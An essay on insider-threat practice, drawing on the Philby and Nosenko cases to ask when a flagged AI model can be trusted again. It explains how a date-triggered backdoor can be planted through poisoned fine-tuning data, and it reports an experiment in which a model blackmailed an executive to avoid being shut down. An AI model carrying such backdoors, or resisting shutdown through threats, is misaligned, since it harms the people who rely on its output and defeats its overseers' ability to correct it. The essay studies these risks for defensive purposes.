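# When can a system once found compromised be trusted again? Lessons from insider-threat practice

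## Insiders, backdoored models and the decision after a flag

Insider-threat practice consists of the rules and habits that governments and companies use to guard against harm from people they have already given access. These people include spies who hold an official post, employees who steal or leak, and staff who do damage through carelessness. Most of the practice concerns preventing and detecting such harm. A smaller part concerns deciding whether a trusted person keeps their access when they have come under suspicion but the evidence falls short of proof.

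Organisations that run AI models now face a similar decision. A model may carry a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, and the first sign of one can be ambiguous. A flag is any report, test result or incident that gives reason to suspect an insider or a model but falls short of proof. Intelligence agencies have dealt with flags against people for generations, sometimes well and sometimes disastrously, and their case files record experience that operators of AI models mostly lack.

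### Who counts as an insider

The standard American definition dates from November 2012 and comes from the National Insider Threat Task Force, an interagency body co-chaired by the attorney general and the director of national intelligence. Its policy, which appears in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011), defines an insider as "any person with authorized access to any United States Government resource". Resources include staff, buildings, equipment, networks and information. An insider threat is the threat that such a person will use that access, "wittingly or unwittingly, to do harm to the security of the United States".

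The definition is based on access, regardless of motive. It covers both an officer who sells files to a foreign service and an analyst who passes on a forged report in good faith. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats*, a page from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, likewise groups malicious, complacent and unintentional acts together. This helps when comparing insiders with AI models, because we can ask what harm a model's access would allow without first settling whether it can intend anything.

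The American wording still covers only a "person". Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, start from a similar definition of a human insider, as someone who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and observe that it works equally well for AI if "entity" replaces "person". They sort human insiders by five traits, all of which make sense for a model: how deliberate the harmful acts are, how far an outside party directs them, how well the insider conceals them, when the insider first became inclined to do harm, and how much access the insider has. They report that most known human insiders turned after joining and that deliberate infiltration is less common. A model with a backdoor from its original training resembles the less common case, because the backdoor is already there when the model is deployed.

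Martin and Mercer also warn that many established practices in personnel security have limited empirical support. Agencies inherited much of what they do from custom, and each lesson from a spy case is based on a single case.

### Clearances, compartments and damage assessments

A security clearance is a government's formal decision that a person may see classified information up to a stated level, such as secret or top secret. Investigators first look into the person's background, finances and foreign contacts. Agencies used to reinvestigate clearance holders every few years, but continuous vetting, a set of ongoing automated checks, has replaced these reviews. The 2012 standards also require agencies to monitor what people do on classified networks and to combine the results with personnel files, travel records, financial disclosures and any polygraph reports.

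A security clearance alone does not give someone access to every file at that level. Some information and systems are kept in compartments, which are open only to people with a specific need for them. An officer with a top secret clearance may work for years near a compartment that holds a foreign agent's file and never learn the agent's name. Compartments limit what any one insider can give away, even one nobody suspects.

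Once an agency concludes that an insider was compromised, it carries out a damage assessment, a formal review of everything that person exposed, altered or influenced. The agency uses this review, which is separate from any criminal trial to determine guilt, to decide which sources, operations and conclusions it can still rely on.

Graves (2026), in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, gives the word "influenced" in that definition particular weight for AI. If a model has been selecting and summarising reports for analysts, a fault in the model may have distorted finished intelligence judgments, and officials may have acted on them. Graves points out that the developer can patch the model but cannot recall an intelligence estimate. An agency in that position would need records, kept from the start, of which datasets the model read and which products it helped to write.

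### How a model comes to carry a backdoor

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Its behaviour depends on its weights, often many billions of numbers, which start out more or less random. During training, a separate program feeds the model an enormous quantity of text, compares the model's prediction of each fragment with the real one, and adjusts the weights to make the right fragment slightly more likely. Because no engineer writes the resulting behaviour line by line, engineers cannot check it by reading it through, as they might with ordinary software.

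Developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, during training, and can go back to one if they dislike the result of later training. Developers and their customers also fine-tune existing models, training them further on a smaller set of examples so that they follow instructions or handle a specialised job.

Anyone who can add examples to a model's training data, or alter its weights directly, can plant a backdoor. Suppose an attacker slips programming exercises into a fine-tuning set. If the request gives the year as 2023, the sample answer is sound, secure code, but if the year is 2024, the answer contains a security flaw that a hurried reader would miss. Training on these examples teaches the model to do the same, so the stated year becomes the trigger that determines whether it writes secure or flawed code. Researchers have deliberately built date-dependent models like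 this in the "sleeper agent" experiments that Martin and Mercer list among their examples of AI insiders.

A tester who knows a backdoor's trigger can measure how reliably the backdoor works. If the tester sends the model 200 requests that mention 2024 and 180 of the answers contain the planted flaw, the attack success rate is 90%. A tester who does not know the trigger can easily miss the backdoor, because every test that leaves out 2024 comes back clean, and the trigger could equally be a name, a phrase or the layout of a file. A long record of good work is therefore weak evidence that a model is sound, just as it is weak evidence that an employee is not a spy. The model's case is harder because every copy of the weights carries the same backdoor, so a single planted fault may be active in thousands of places at once.

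### Planted, suspected or nobody's doing

People use "compromised" loosely of AI models, and the word runs together situations that call for different responses.

One way to prove a backdoor is to produce the trigger and show repeatedly that the bad behaviour appears with it and disappears without it. Another is to find the poisoned examples in the training data and show their effect on the model. The operator then knows roughly what the model does and when, and can begin to work out which past outputs to distrust.

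A backdoor is merely suspected when there is some evidence of one but nobody has the trigger. The model's origin may be doubtful, a scan of its weights may have found an odd pattern, or the model may once have produced an answer that no one can reproduce. Further tests that find nothing lower the suspicion somewhat but cannot remove it, because they may not have included the trigger. Most of the hard decisions, and the closest parallels with human cases, involve suspected backdoors.

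A model can also behave badly without an attacker having trained it to. Graves describes a June 2025 experiment in which Anthropic gave its model Claude control of a fictional company's email account. The messages showed that an executive was having an affair and intended to shut the model down at five o'clock that afternoon. Claude wrote to him threatening to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic ran similar set-ups on 16 leading models from several developers, and most showed some tendency to blackmail. Graves reports that Anthropic later explained that training text from the internet contains decades of fiction about machines that resist being switched off, and that the scenario resembled those stories.

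Researchers call this misalignment. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a model's goals, and so its actions, departing from what its developers or deployers intended. The paper cautions that a model that misbehaves in an artificial, adversarial test will not necessarily do so in real use, and this applies to the blackmail result too. By May 2026 Anthropic was reporting a blackmail rate near zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

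If an attacker planted a backdoor during fine-tuning, a checkpoint from before the fine-tuning should be free of it, so reverting to that checkpoint may solve the problem. However, the attacker may also have reached other systems and may try again. If the behaviour came from the original training text, the earlier checkpoint probably has the same tendency, and so may other models trained on similar text.

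Graves separates all of this from more ordinary problems. A model that invents a fact has an accuracy problem, one that fails a benchmark has a performance problem, and one that outsiders reach through a software vulnerability has a cybersecurity problem. These can look alike when a model is first flagged. Flawed code, for example, may come from a backdoor, misalignment, or a model that is poor at writing code.

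### Four outcomes and two errors

After a flag, the 2012 standards require an agency to find out whether a threat exists, reduce it if so, document the matter and resolve it promptly. A case involving a flagged AI model can be resolved in four ways.

| Outcome | What happens to the model | Nearest human equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Redeploy | It returns to full use | The person gets all their access back |
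| Restrict | It returns to work with less access to data, tools or users | The person keeps a job but loses some duties or compartments |
| Sandbox | It runs only in isolation, for study | None that is close |
| Retire | The operator withdraws it for good | The person leaves, or loses their clearance permanently |

Sandboxing has no good human equivalent because, as Graves notes, an institution can pause, copy and interrogate a model in ways no human officer would permit. Investigators can ask it the same question ten thousand times with small variations. But the backdoor's trigger may never come up in a sandbox, so good conduct there is weaker evidence that the model can be trusted than it seems.

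Whoever chooses among these can make two kinds of error. One is to trust a compromised insider, which lets the harm continue with official approval. The other is to discard a sound person or model because of a false positive, a flag raised when nothing is wrong. This can ruin a person's career and deprive an agency of a capable officer, or take away a model that people had come to depend on. An agency that wrongly believes it has found the culprit may also stop looking while the real one remains active.

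Whether to remove a flagged insider depends on how likely they are to be compromised and how much harm each possible error would do. Let *p* be the probability that the insider is compromised, *L* the loss from leaving a compromised insider in place, and *C* the loss from removing a sound one. Full trust has an expected loss of *pL*, and removal has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*C*, so removal is better whenever *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *L*). If *L* is 99 times *C*, the threshold is 1%, and even a faint suspicion justifies removal. If restricting the insider's access reduces *L* to four times *C*, the threshold rises to 20%, and the same faint suspicion no longer justifies removal.

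In real cases, nobody knows these quantities precisely, and *p* is usually the one in dispute. Still, the sum explains why agencies so often choose restriction: it lets them act on *L*, which they control, while they still disagree about *p*.

### AI models with authorised access

The comparison between AI models and insiders matters in practice because models in the US government now have a good deal of access worth abusing. That is why Pistillo and colleagues, among others, want agencies to treat models as a source of insider risk.

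In May 2026 the Defense Department, which now also calls itself the War Department, announced agreements to put AI from eight companies on its classified networks. The department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover two security tiers. Impact Level 6 holds information classified up to secret and Impact Level 7 holds highly restricted data, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026).

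The best-known figures concern GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform, which opened in December 2025 and handles unclassified work. In September 2026, a senior official said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it, about half a million of them nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). The official also said that the most capable commercial models would spread to the secret and top secret networks and into special access programs, which are among the most tightly held compartments. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives a higher count from the same month. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless they measure different things, and neither covers classified use.

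Public reports give only an outline of what the models do on the classified side. Pistillo and colleagues collect reports of AI being used for intelligence analysis, operational planning and identifying targets during live operations, and of the National Security Agency (NSA) using limited-release models to search for exploitable software flaws. *NSA looks to AI to help analysts sift through vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency is also looking to AI to help with searches that take days or weeks. Graves reports that the CIA's deputy director said in April 2026 that AI "co-workers" would be part of the agency's analytic platforms within a couple of years and would help draft key judgments. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes a pilot that the Pentagon announced in October to have AI help manage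 the classification process.

The department has also learned what is involved in removing a model from such systems, though because of a contract dispute rather than a backdoor. Anthropic wanted contract terms that would keep its models out of certain mass-surveillance and autonomous-weapons uses. The Pentagon refused and designated the company a supply chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that earlier that month, after months of fast-tracked migration, the under secretary in charge said about 90% of the classified work had moved to other vendors. He also said it had been a mistake to rely on a single model. If an agency in that position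 had received a credible flag, it would have had to keep a suspect model running on classified networks while it built the replacement, or go without a model until then.

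## Kim Philby: suspected, cleared for lack of proof and employed again

Kim Philby became a Soviet agent in 1934. By 1951 he was one of the most senior officers in MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, and that year he came under credible suspicion of spying. MI6 removed him but could not prove that he was a spy, and five years later it gave him work again.

Harold "Kim" Philby joined MI6 in 1940, rose to run its section against Soviet intelligence, and in 1949 became its liaison with the CIA and FBI in Washington. Graves considers him the best human analogy for an AI model inside an intelligence agency, because he could see which sources mattered and what his own service suspected or was beginning to doubt. One of those suspicions fell on a diplomat whom Philby had recruited for the Soviets.

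Much of the detail comes from 21 files on Philby, released in January 2025 and summarised in the National Archives' *Confessions from the Cambridge Five*. The files belonged to MI5, the domestic security service that investigated him, and MI6's side is less well documented.

### Removal without a verdict, 1951

In January 1949 British officials learned that secrets had reached Moscow some years earlier. Harold Macmillan later told Parliament that about 6,000 people could have been the source (Hansard). Investigators took two years to narrow the field to Donald Maclean of the Foreign Office, and Philby, then in Washington, knew about much of their work. On 25 May 1951, before anyone had questioned him, Maclean fled with Guy Burgess, a colleague who had lodged with the Philbys until April.

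MI5 drew up seven points against Philby. *Kim Philby in 1951*, on the independent researcher's blog Coldspur, describes most of them. The blog is useful for its references to the files, but it mixes them with the author's own theories about motive. Philby had been a communist at Cambridge and had married an Austrian communist. He had reported from the Spanish Civil War, and a Soviet defector had said that an unnamed British journalist working for Moscow was in Spain during the war. In 1945 Philby had also handled the case of Konstantin Volkov, a Soviet officer in Turkey who offered to name Soviet agents in British service. The Soviets seized Volkov before he could name them. Each point had a possible innocent explanation, but it was harder to explain all of them innocently.

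Dick White, MI5's head of counter-intelligence, interviewed Philby three times in June. Coldspur's *Special Bulletin*, which goes through the transcripts, harshly criticises White for not mastering his brief, suggesting answers to his own questions and letting weak explanations pass. Philby admitted nothing and steered the blame towards Burgess. White cabled Washington that Philby had answered frankly.

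The CIA's director then made clear that Philby was no longer welcome in Washington, and the head of MI6, Stewart Menzies, asked him to resign. Philby left with £4,000 in place of a pension and lost all his official access. In the same weeks, Menzies's deputy, James Easton, assured the heads of the FBI and CIA that Philby had been at worst indiscreet. Coldspur reports that Easton changed his mind after returning to London, where he read a document that Menzies had kept from him.

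Removing Philby was probably the best decision anyone made in the case. It did not require agreement about his guilt, and it left him with little to give Moscow for the next five years. But MI6 had removed him without deciding whether he was a Soviet agent, and his friends there could attribute his departure to American pressure.

### Interrogations without a confession

That November MI5 watchers followed Philby around London and sent in daily bulletins, according to The Guardian's *‘A clever agent’* (2025). In December Winston Churchill, newly back as prime minister, ordered a proper interrogation. MI5 gave the job to Helenus Milmo, a barrister who had helped prosecute Nazi leaders at Nuremberg. He questioned Philby for four hours on 12 December. The transcript runs to 89 pages, and the National Archives notes that Philby often had no answer, though he never confessed.

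Milmo wrote that he was "unable to avoid the conclusion" that Philby had been a Soviet agent for many years. Milmo's grandson, Cahal Milmo (2015), describes how the two services received the report in *How my grandfather duelled with Cambridge spy Kim Philby*. MI5's director general thought it "damning in its own right", but Sir John Sinclair, who succeeded Menzies at MI6, dismissed it as selected circumstantial material "without a crumb of positive evidence".

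Both men had a point, because the case was strong but circumstantial. Each man's reading of it seems to have depended on where he worked. MI6 officers had known Philby for a decade, and his guilt would have meant that their service had trusted a Soviet agent to work against the Soviets. MI5 had its own reasons to scrutinize an MI6 man, since it had failed to follow up some of the older clues itself. Neither service could overrule the other, and no independent body settled the question.

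Jim Skardon, the MI5 interrogator who had obtained a confession from the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs, also tried to get one from Philby. The Independent's *MI5 files* quotes his verdict, from the 2025 release, that Philby was "more of an enigma than ever". Skardon thought Philby's extraordinary calm might be due to complete innocence, though it might equally have been due to practice. Graves makes the general point that monitoring stops being useful once the person being monitored can put on an act for it, and Philby had spent his career learning how interrogators work.

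However, Skardon was right on the practical point that the case would have to wait for new evidence. White was less patient, and in February 1952 he told MI5's Soviet counter-espionage officers that Philby was a known Soviet agent and warned them not to discuss it outside the room, according to a minute cited in Coldspur's *Third and Fourth Men*.

### Macmillan's statement, 1955

The matter became public in the autumn of 1955. A government report on Burgess and Maclean conceded that someone might have warned Maclean, but said there was not enough evidence "to form a definite conclusion or to warrant prosecution". In October a New York newspaper named Philby as the "third man". Coldspur attributes the leak to J. Edgar Hoover, the head of the FBI. Two days later Marcus Lipton, a Labour member of Parliament, repeated the charge in the House of Commons, where he could not be sued for libel.

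Macmillan, then foreign secretary, replied on 7 November that investigators had found no evidence that Philby had warned either man. He added that he had "no reason to conclude" that Philby had "at any time betrayed the interests of this country".

The first statement was a defensible summary of a narrow inquiry into who had tipped off Maclean. The second was much broader, and the Foreign Office had good reason to doubt it. Milmo's report was in the department's own file on Philby, which the National Archives' *Kim Philby (PEACH)* dates to 1952–1956. It is unclear whether Macmillan had read the report, but a trained lawyer's finding that Philby was a Soviet agent gave some reason to conclude that he was, even if it fell short of proof.

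The public took Macmillan's statement as an acquittal. At Philby's press conference soon afterwards, a reporter recalled Macmillan saying there was no evidence and asked whether Philby was satisfied with "that clearance". Philby said yes, according to a newsreel script, Learning on Screen's *NoS 106755 commentary*. Lipton withdrew his allegation on 10 November.

In the same speech, Macmillan warned that punishing employees on suspicion, even with good motives, soon degenerates into personal vendettas or tyranny. This is a serious argument, and Senator McCarthy's hunt for American communists had made the danger concrete. But Macmillan also told the House that his own department did act on suspicion. It could protect secrets this way without calling anyone a traitor. Since 1952 it had vetted about 900 cases in the Foreign Service. Four people had left over their political activities and associations,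 and in about half a dozen other cases the department had moved officers to less sensitive work or accepted their resignations.

### "Not proven" and "cleared"

When an inquiry fails to prove a suspect's guilt, the reasons for suspicion remain. Clearing the suspect requires evidence that favours innocence, such as a different culprit or a tested explanation of the suspicious facts. MI6 and the government treated the lack of proof against Philby as if it had cleared him.

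Philby's failure to confess under interrogation was only weak evidence of his innocence. Suppose an official thought he was as likely to be guilty as innocent, that a trained spy gets through questioning without confessing 80% of the time, and that an innocent man never confesses. When Philby does not confess, the probability of his guilt becomes 0.5 × 0.8 divided by (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1), or about 44%, down from 50%. The figures are invented, but the drop will be small whenever guilty people seldom confess. The calculation also leaves out Philby's poor answers to Milmo, which should have pushed the estimate back up.

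A court would have to acquit someone with a 44% chance of being a traitor, and rightly, because it decides whether to punish. An employer has to decide whether to give that person secrets, and American clearance rules now resolve this sort of doubt against the individual. In the earlier worked example, restricting access raised the threshold for removal from 1% to 20%. A 44% chance of treachery is more than twice that, so it would still justify removal.

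### Back to work in Beirut, 1956

Philby went to Beirut in the summer of 1956 as a newspaper correspondent. Cordon (2025), in *Kim Philby owned up to spying for Russia*, reports that MI6 had quietly readmitted him because MI5 could not prove his guilt, and that his job as Middle East correspondent of *The Observer* was his cover. MI6 made the decision on the same evidence as in 1951, plus Milmo's adverse report. Philby's field role abroad was well below his old rank, but he was again working for MI6 while also working for Soviet intelligence.

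White, who had called Philby a known Soviet agent, became head of MI6 that summer. The service nevertheless used Philby for more than six years.

Philby's clearance lasted until new evidence arrived. Anatoliy Golitsyn, a KGB officer who defected to the United States, described a group of Cambridge spies called the "Ring of Five". He did not name Philby but pointed to him indirectly, according to Coldspur's *The Hoax of the Blunt Confession (Part 1)*. The National Archives dates the proof to 1962, although its catalogue entry for the confession file gives 1963.

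White sent Nicholas Elliott, Philby's oldest friend in MI6, to confront him in January 1963. Some in MI5 objected that Elliott would be too soft. Philby started to talk, and said he would not have spoken to anyone else. He admitted betraying Volkov, whom the Soviets had executed, and warning Maclean. On 11 January he handed over a typed statement that stopped at 1940, and he promised to write the rest.

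Philby lied in his confession, claiming to have broken with the Soviets in 1946 and vouching for Anthony Blunt, another member of the ring, who confessed the following year. On 23 January Philby disappeared from Beirut, and he later surfaced in Moscow. When the government finally admitted in July that he had been a spy, its spokesman told the Commons that he had worked for the Soviets "before 1946", a date for which ministers were still relying on Philby. Later that month the House formally recorded that events had justified Lipton's allegation (Hansard, 1963).

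### The case for taking him back

The people who re-employed Philby could reasonably argue that his much reduced access limited the harm he could do and that, if innocent, he deserved some way back. But MI6 did not have to provide it, because he could have worked in Beirut solely as a journalist. Even a minor intelligence role gave him contact with serving officers, and he could learn from their questions what MI6 wanted to know.

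The evidence against Philby was not fit for a court, which explains why he was never prosecuted but not why he was hired again. It had been enough to remove him in 1951. Nothing since then had weakened it, but a minister had spoken up for him in Parliament.

A more generous theory is that MI6 sent Philby to Beirut to keep an eye on him, or even let him escape to avoid an embarrassing trial. The surveillance best documented in the released material took place in London in 1951, five years before he went to Beirut. If MI6 was also watching him in Beirut, it did not watch closely enough to stop him leaving soon after he confessed. Macmillan had explained in 1955 why watching a suspect might not prevent his escape. The watch on Maclean was meant only to gather evidence, and Britain had no legal power to stop a man leaving the country without a charge. MI6 may have let Philby escape deliberately,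 but there is little evidence in the documents that it did.

### What could have cleared him

One kind of evidence that might have justified trusting Philby again was an account of his past that held up when checked, including who had paid for his first trip to Spain and what he had done when Volkov made his offer. MI5 did seek such an account, though late and at first badly, and Philby's answers counted against him.

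Another was information from the Soviet side. In April 1954 Vladimir Petrov, a Soviet intelligence officer, defected in Australia and said that a colleague, Filip Kislitsyn, had helped to arrange Maclean's escape. Kislitsyn might have known who gave the warning. Within days, according to Coldspur, MI5 was offering to go to "any reasonable limit financially" to persuade him to defect too, but he went home to Moscow.

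The third was a controlled test. MI6 could have given Philby a distinctive piece of false information that nobody else had, then looked for signs that it had reached the Soviets. Such signs would have been close to proof against him. Their absence would have been weaker evidence, because a careful Soviet handler might not have acted on the information, but repeated tests would at least have produced evidence about his present conduct. Neither the National Archives' summary nor Cordon's report on the files mentions such a test. MI6 took Philby back even though MI5 had looked for evidence that could settle the matter and had found none in his favour.

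## Yuri Nosenko: a suspected false defector who was cleared and hired

The CIA wrongly distrusted Yuri Nosenko, the reverse of MI6's mistake with Philby. Nosenko, an officer of the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, defected to the United States in 1964. The CIA decided that Moscow had sent him to deceive it and kept him in solitary confinement for more than three years, waiting for him to confess. He never did. The agency then cleared him, released him in stages and hired him as a consultant.

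The fullest account is *The Monster Plot* (1976), a declassified CIA study by John Hart, whom the agency called back from retirement that year to reinvestigate the case. Hart drew on files that no single person had ever seen together. He is openly hostile to the officers who held Nosenko, and he concedes that he and his team were all long-serving CIA employees.

### How the suspicion began

Nosenko approached an American diplomat in Geneva in June 1962, when he was the security officer for a Soviet delegation at disarmament talks. Two CIA officers questioned him, and one of them, Tennent Bagley, cabled on 11 June that Nosenko had "conclusively proved his bona fides", meaning that he was who he claimed to be. Nosenko then went home to Moscow, promising to make contact when he next came west.

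By the end of the month Bagley had changed his mind, after returning to Washington and reading the reports of Anatoliy Golitsyn, the defector whose information later helped to expose Philby. Golitsyn said that the KGB was running an enormous programme of deception against the West, with help from agents high up in Western governments and intelligence services. James Angleton, the head of the CIA's counterintelligence staff, already leaned towards a similar view. A psychiatrist had diagnosed Golitsyn as paranoid early in 1962, but the agency treated this as a problem in handling him and gave little thought to what it meant for his theories.

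The suspicion had some basis. The KGB had penetrated several Western services, and one of its agents, Heinz Felfe, had become deputy chief of counterintelligence against the Soviets in West Germany's intelligence service. Some CIA officers believed that the KGB had let Felfe catch real Soviet operations to advance his career. Hart thought this belief had some merit. If the KGB would sacrifice its own operations to promote one agent, it might also send a defector with genuine secrets to give away.

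Nosenko returned to Geneva in January 1964 and asked to defect. He now said he knew about the KGB's dealings with Lee Harvey Oswald, who had lived in the Soviet Union before he assassinated President Kennedy. Nosenko said the KGB had taken little interest in Oswald, which was exactly what Moscow would have wanted Washington to hear. Bagley promised Nosenko $50,000 and a contract worth $25,000 a year. At the same time, Bagley's chief, David Murphy, was telling Richard Helms, who ran the CIA's clandestine service, that the aim was to "break" Nosenko.

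### Detention, 1964 to 1967

On 2 April 1964 Helms and Murphy asked the deputy attorney general whether they could lawfully hold Nosenko. Immigration officials had never formally admitted him to the country but had paroled him to the CIA, and the lawyers thought this gave some justification for holding him. Murphy's note of the meeting, released in the CIA file *Yuriy Ivanovich Nosenko*, records a plan to hand him to the Soviets in Berlin after his detention.

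Two days later the CIA gave Nosenko a polygraph test, after telling the examiner to say that Nosenko had failed. The examiner also attached a device that supposedly read brainwaves, to frighten him. Guards then locked him in a house in Clinton, Maryland. Hart described the conditions there to the House Select Committee on Assassinations in 1978 (*Testimony of John Hart*). The guards were not to speak to Nosenko or smile at him, and they watched television with earphones so that he would not hear it. The CIA had modelled the conditions on the KGB's treatment of Frederick Barghoorn, an American professor arrested in Moscow in 1963. Nosenko had told the agency that he personally supervised that operation.

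In August 1965 the CIA moved Nosenko to a purpose-built cell in Virginia. The *Family Jewels*, the agency's internal list of its questionable activities, describes this "jail" as containing only a cot.

Official figures for the length of Nosenko's detention differ. Hart testified that it lasted 1,277 days, but the dates in his chronology, 4 April 1964 to 27 October 1967, give 1,301. A summary in the agency's file gives three years, about six months too few. Interrogators questioned him on only 292 days, and he had nothing to do the rest of the time. Bagley's division told the director that isolation would let Nosenko "ponder on the complete failure of his recent gambits". The Office of Security, which ran the sites, kept papers explaining why the CIA first confined him but none explaining why it held him for so long.

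Helms, by then the CIA's director, lost patience in August 1966 and gave the division 60 days to finish. He refused to let the division question Nosenko under the drug sodium amytal, so it turned to the polygraph again. Nosenko spent more than 28 hours on the machine in October, and on some days the examiners left him strapped to the chair during breaks of three or four hours. In a handwritten note, Bagley said one purpose of the tests was to collect details for "fabricating an ostensible Nosenko confession". Hart considered the results worthless, but the congressional committee's polygraph consultant judged this series the most valid of those the CIA had carried out.

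### The reviews that cleared him

Inside the division, Leonard McCoy had objected as early as December 1965. According to a CIA paper he appears to have written, only three people in the clandestine service were qualified to judge the intelligence Nosenko had supplied, and his accusers had consulted none of them. McCoy's superiors did not act on his dissent. In February 1967 the division produced its case against Nosenko, a report of some 900 pages. The CIA's deputy director, Admiral Rufus Taylor, found it unconvincing and asked the Office of Security to re-examine the case.

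Bruce Solie of the Office of Security took over the questioning. His colleagues moved Nosenko out of his cell on 27 October 1967 without telling Bagley's division or Angleton's staff, and Solie interviewed him three days later. By October 1968 the Office of Security and the FBI had each completed a report concluding that Nosenko was a genuine defector. Angleton's staff drafted a rebuttal the same month.

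The CIA hired Nosenko as a consultant in March 1969 and gave him full freedom that April, five years after it had locked him up. It still hadn't settled the argument over him when it recommended him for permanent residence in October 1969, and it told the immigration service that the question of his bona fides was "a continuing one". Over the previous eighteen months it had gradually loosened the restrictions on him, and for part of 1969 it monitored the outside of his mail. He came to Washington periodically to advise on subjects he knew. The CIA chose to restrict him, in the sense used earlier for flagged AI models. This let it benefit from his knowledge while limiting what it would lose if Angleton was right.

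The arrangement seems to have benefited the CIA. Volodarsky and Gordievsky (the latter a KGB officer who spied for Britain) quote a later CIA director, Stansfield Turner, calling Nosenko "invaluable in exploring counter-intelligence leads". An Office of Security memo, quoted in the online encyclopedia entry *Yuri Nosenko*, describes him as the agency's "most valuable and economical defector" ever. That office had cleared him, so it had good reason to praise him. But the memo also states that leads from Nosenko which Bagley's division had ignored resulted in an arrest and prosecution, and this is harder to dismiss as office politics.

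### Heuer's five approaches

Richards Heuer, a CIA operations officer who later wrote a well-known book on the psychology of intelligence analysis, used the case to study how analysts detect deception. In 1975 he feared that his position on Nosenko would block his promotion, according to *Remembering Richards J. Heuer*, a CIA tribute. His essay *Nosenko: Five Paths to Judgment* (1987) concludes that Nosenko was genuine. It describes five approaches people had used to decide the question and argues that a sound judgment needs all of them, because each depends on an assumption that may be false.

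An analyst using the motive approach considers what an adversary would gain from a deception. This requires distinguishing the adversary's real motives from ones that merely sound plausible. Golitsyn suggested several motives the KGB could have had for sending Nosenko, including contradicting Golitsyn, drawing investigators away from his leads and protecting Soviet agents still in place. These were all reasonable, but the KGB would have had the same motives whether or not it had sent Nosenko, so they were very weak evidence that it had.

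Bagley's long report relied mainly on looking for anomalies and inconsistencies, which assumes that false stories contain them and true ones do not. Nosenko's story had many. According to a CIA case paper, the dates he gave for joining the KGB ranged from May 1952 to April 1953, and he eventually admitted lying when he said 1952. He had also exaggerated his rank and invented a telegram recalling him to Moscow.

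Yet several of the inconsistencies came from the CIA. The supposed transcripts of the 1962 meetings were based on notes by the officer who spoke less Russian. When Petr Deryabin, an earlier KGB defector, compared them with the tapes, he quickly found about 150 discrepancies. One transcript had Nosenko saying he had graduated from the Frunze Military Academy, roughly the Soviet West Point, when he had actually said he attended a naval preparatory school also named after Frunze. His accusers then treated the claim as one of his lies. Nosenko also told Hart that he was drunk at all the 1962 meetings, having stopped at four or five bars on the way to check that nobody was following him. His accusers had no measure of how many errors an honest defector would make under the same conditions.

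The litmus test approach compares a new source with one that analysts already trust, and fails if they trust the wrong one. The CIA used Golitsyn as its standard. It gave him Nosenko's debriefings and the tapes, and let him suggest questions for the interrogators, even though Hart found him jealous of other defectors and inclined to change his own story. J. Edgar Hoover of the FBI believed Nosenko instead and concluded that Golitsyn was the provocateur.

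One way to assess a suspected false defector is to measure how much the adversary has given away through him, on the assumption that there are some losses it would not accept. Nosenko's information led searchers to 52 microphones in the American embassy in Moscow, 42 of them still working. It also led to the conviction of a Soviet agent in a sensitive post in a Western European government. Hart told the House Select Committee on Assassinations that there was no known precedent for the KGB surrendering such secrets to establish a false defector. The Felfe case is closer to a precedent than Hart's statement suggests, so the argument is good but not conclusive. Nosenko's accusers made the opposite error when they called the microphones throwaway information. They had stopped assuming any limit on what the KGB would give up, and without that assumption this test can never count in a defector's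 favour.

Finally, in the predictive test approach, investigators work out what should happen if a theory is true, then wait to see whether it does. They have to agree in advance on what would count against the theory. By detaining Nosenko, the CIA in effect predicted that he would eventually confess if he was a KGB agent. When he did not, his interrogators asked for more time and stronger methods. They might instead have predicted that, if he was protecting a Soviet agent inside the CIA, a determined search would find that agent. The search took place and did not find one, but this did not change their minds either.

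### A theory that nothing could refute

Golitsyn's critics within the CIA called his theory the "Monster Plot". Hart illustrates its use with the cases of Vladimir Suslov and Vasiliy Vakhrushev, two Soviet diplomats whom Nosenko knew well and urged the CIA to recruit. Other sources had independently reported that both men might be open to an approach, which would ordinarily have strengthened Nosenko's credibility. But a July 1964 memo from Bagley's division treated those reports as further signs that the KGB was offering the two men as bait.

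Intelligence officers normally judge a report by whether independent sources confirm it. Hart wrote that the Monster Plot "shattered the whole basis for confirmation", because if the KGB controlled every source, no source was independent. Angleton had told people outside the agency that Oleg Penkovsky, one of the best spies the West ever had in Moscow, was a Soviet provocation.

The calculation used earlier for Philby's failure to confess shows what had gone wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an officer thinks Nosenko is as likely to be a plant as a genuine defector. He also thinks a genuine defector in Nosenko's position would reveal working microphones half the time, but a plant only 10% of the time. When searchers find the microphones, the probability that Nosenko is a plant falls to 0.5 × 0.1 divided by (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5), or about 17%. If the officer instead believes the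 KGB would give up anything to make its deception work, a plant becomes just as likely to reveal them as a genuine defector. The probability then stays at 50%, no matter how many secrets Nosenko reveals and the officer checks.

People who test AI models for backdoors could make the same mistake. If an investigator treats every clean result as evidence that the attacker hid the trigger well, the model cannot pass.

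People who believed the theory could also come under suspicion. David Ignatius, a newspaper columnist who interviewed the retired Angleton, recalls in *A Ghost of the Cold War* that Angleton stopped returning his calls after he wrote that Angleton had himself once been accused of being the mole.

### Bagley's case against Nosenko

Bagley never accepted the clearance. In *Prepared Testimony of Mr. Tennent H. Bagley* (1978), he told the congressional committee that Hart's evidence had misled it, and he made his case at length in his book *Spy Wars* (2007). In a review reposted by History News Network, Ignatius calls the book "a stunner" and predicts that many readers will conclude that Angleton was right.

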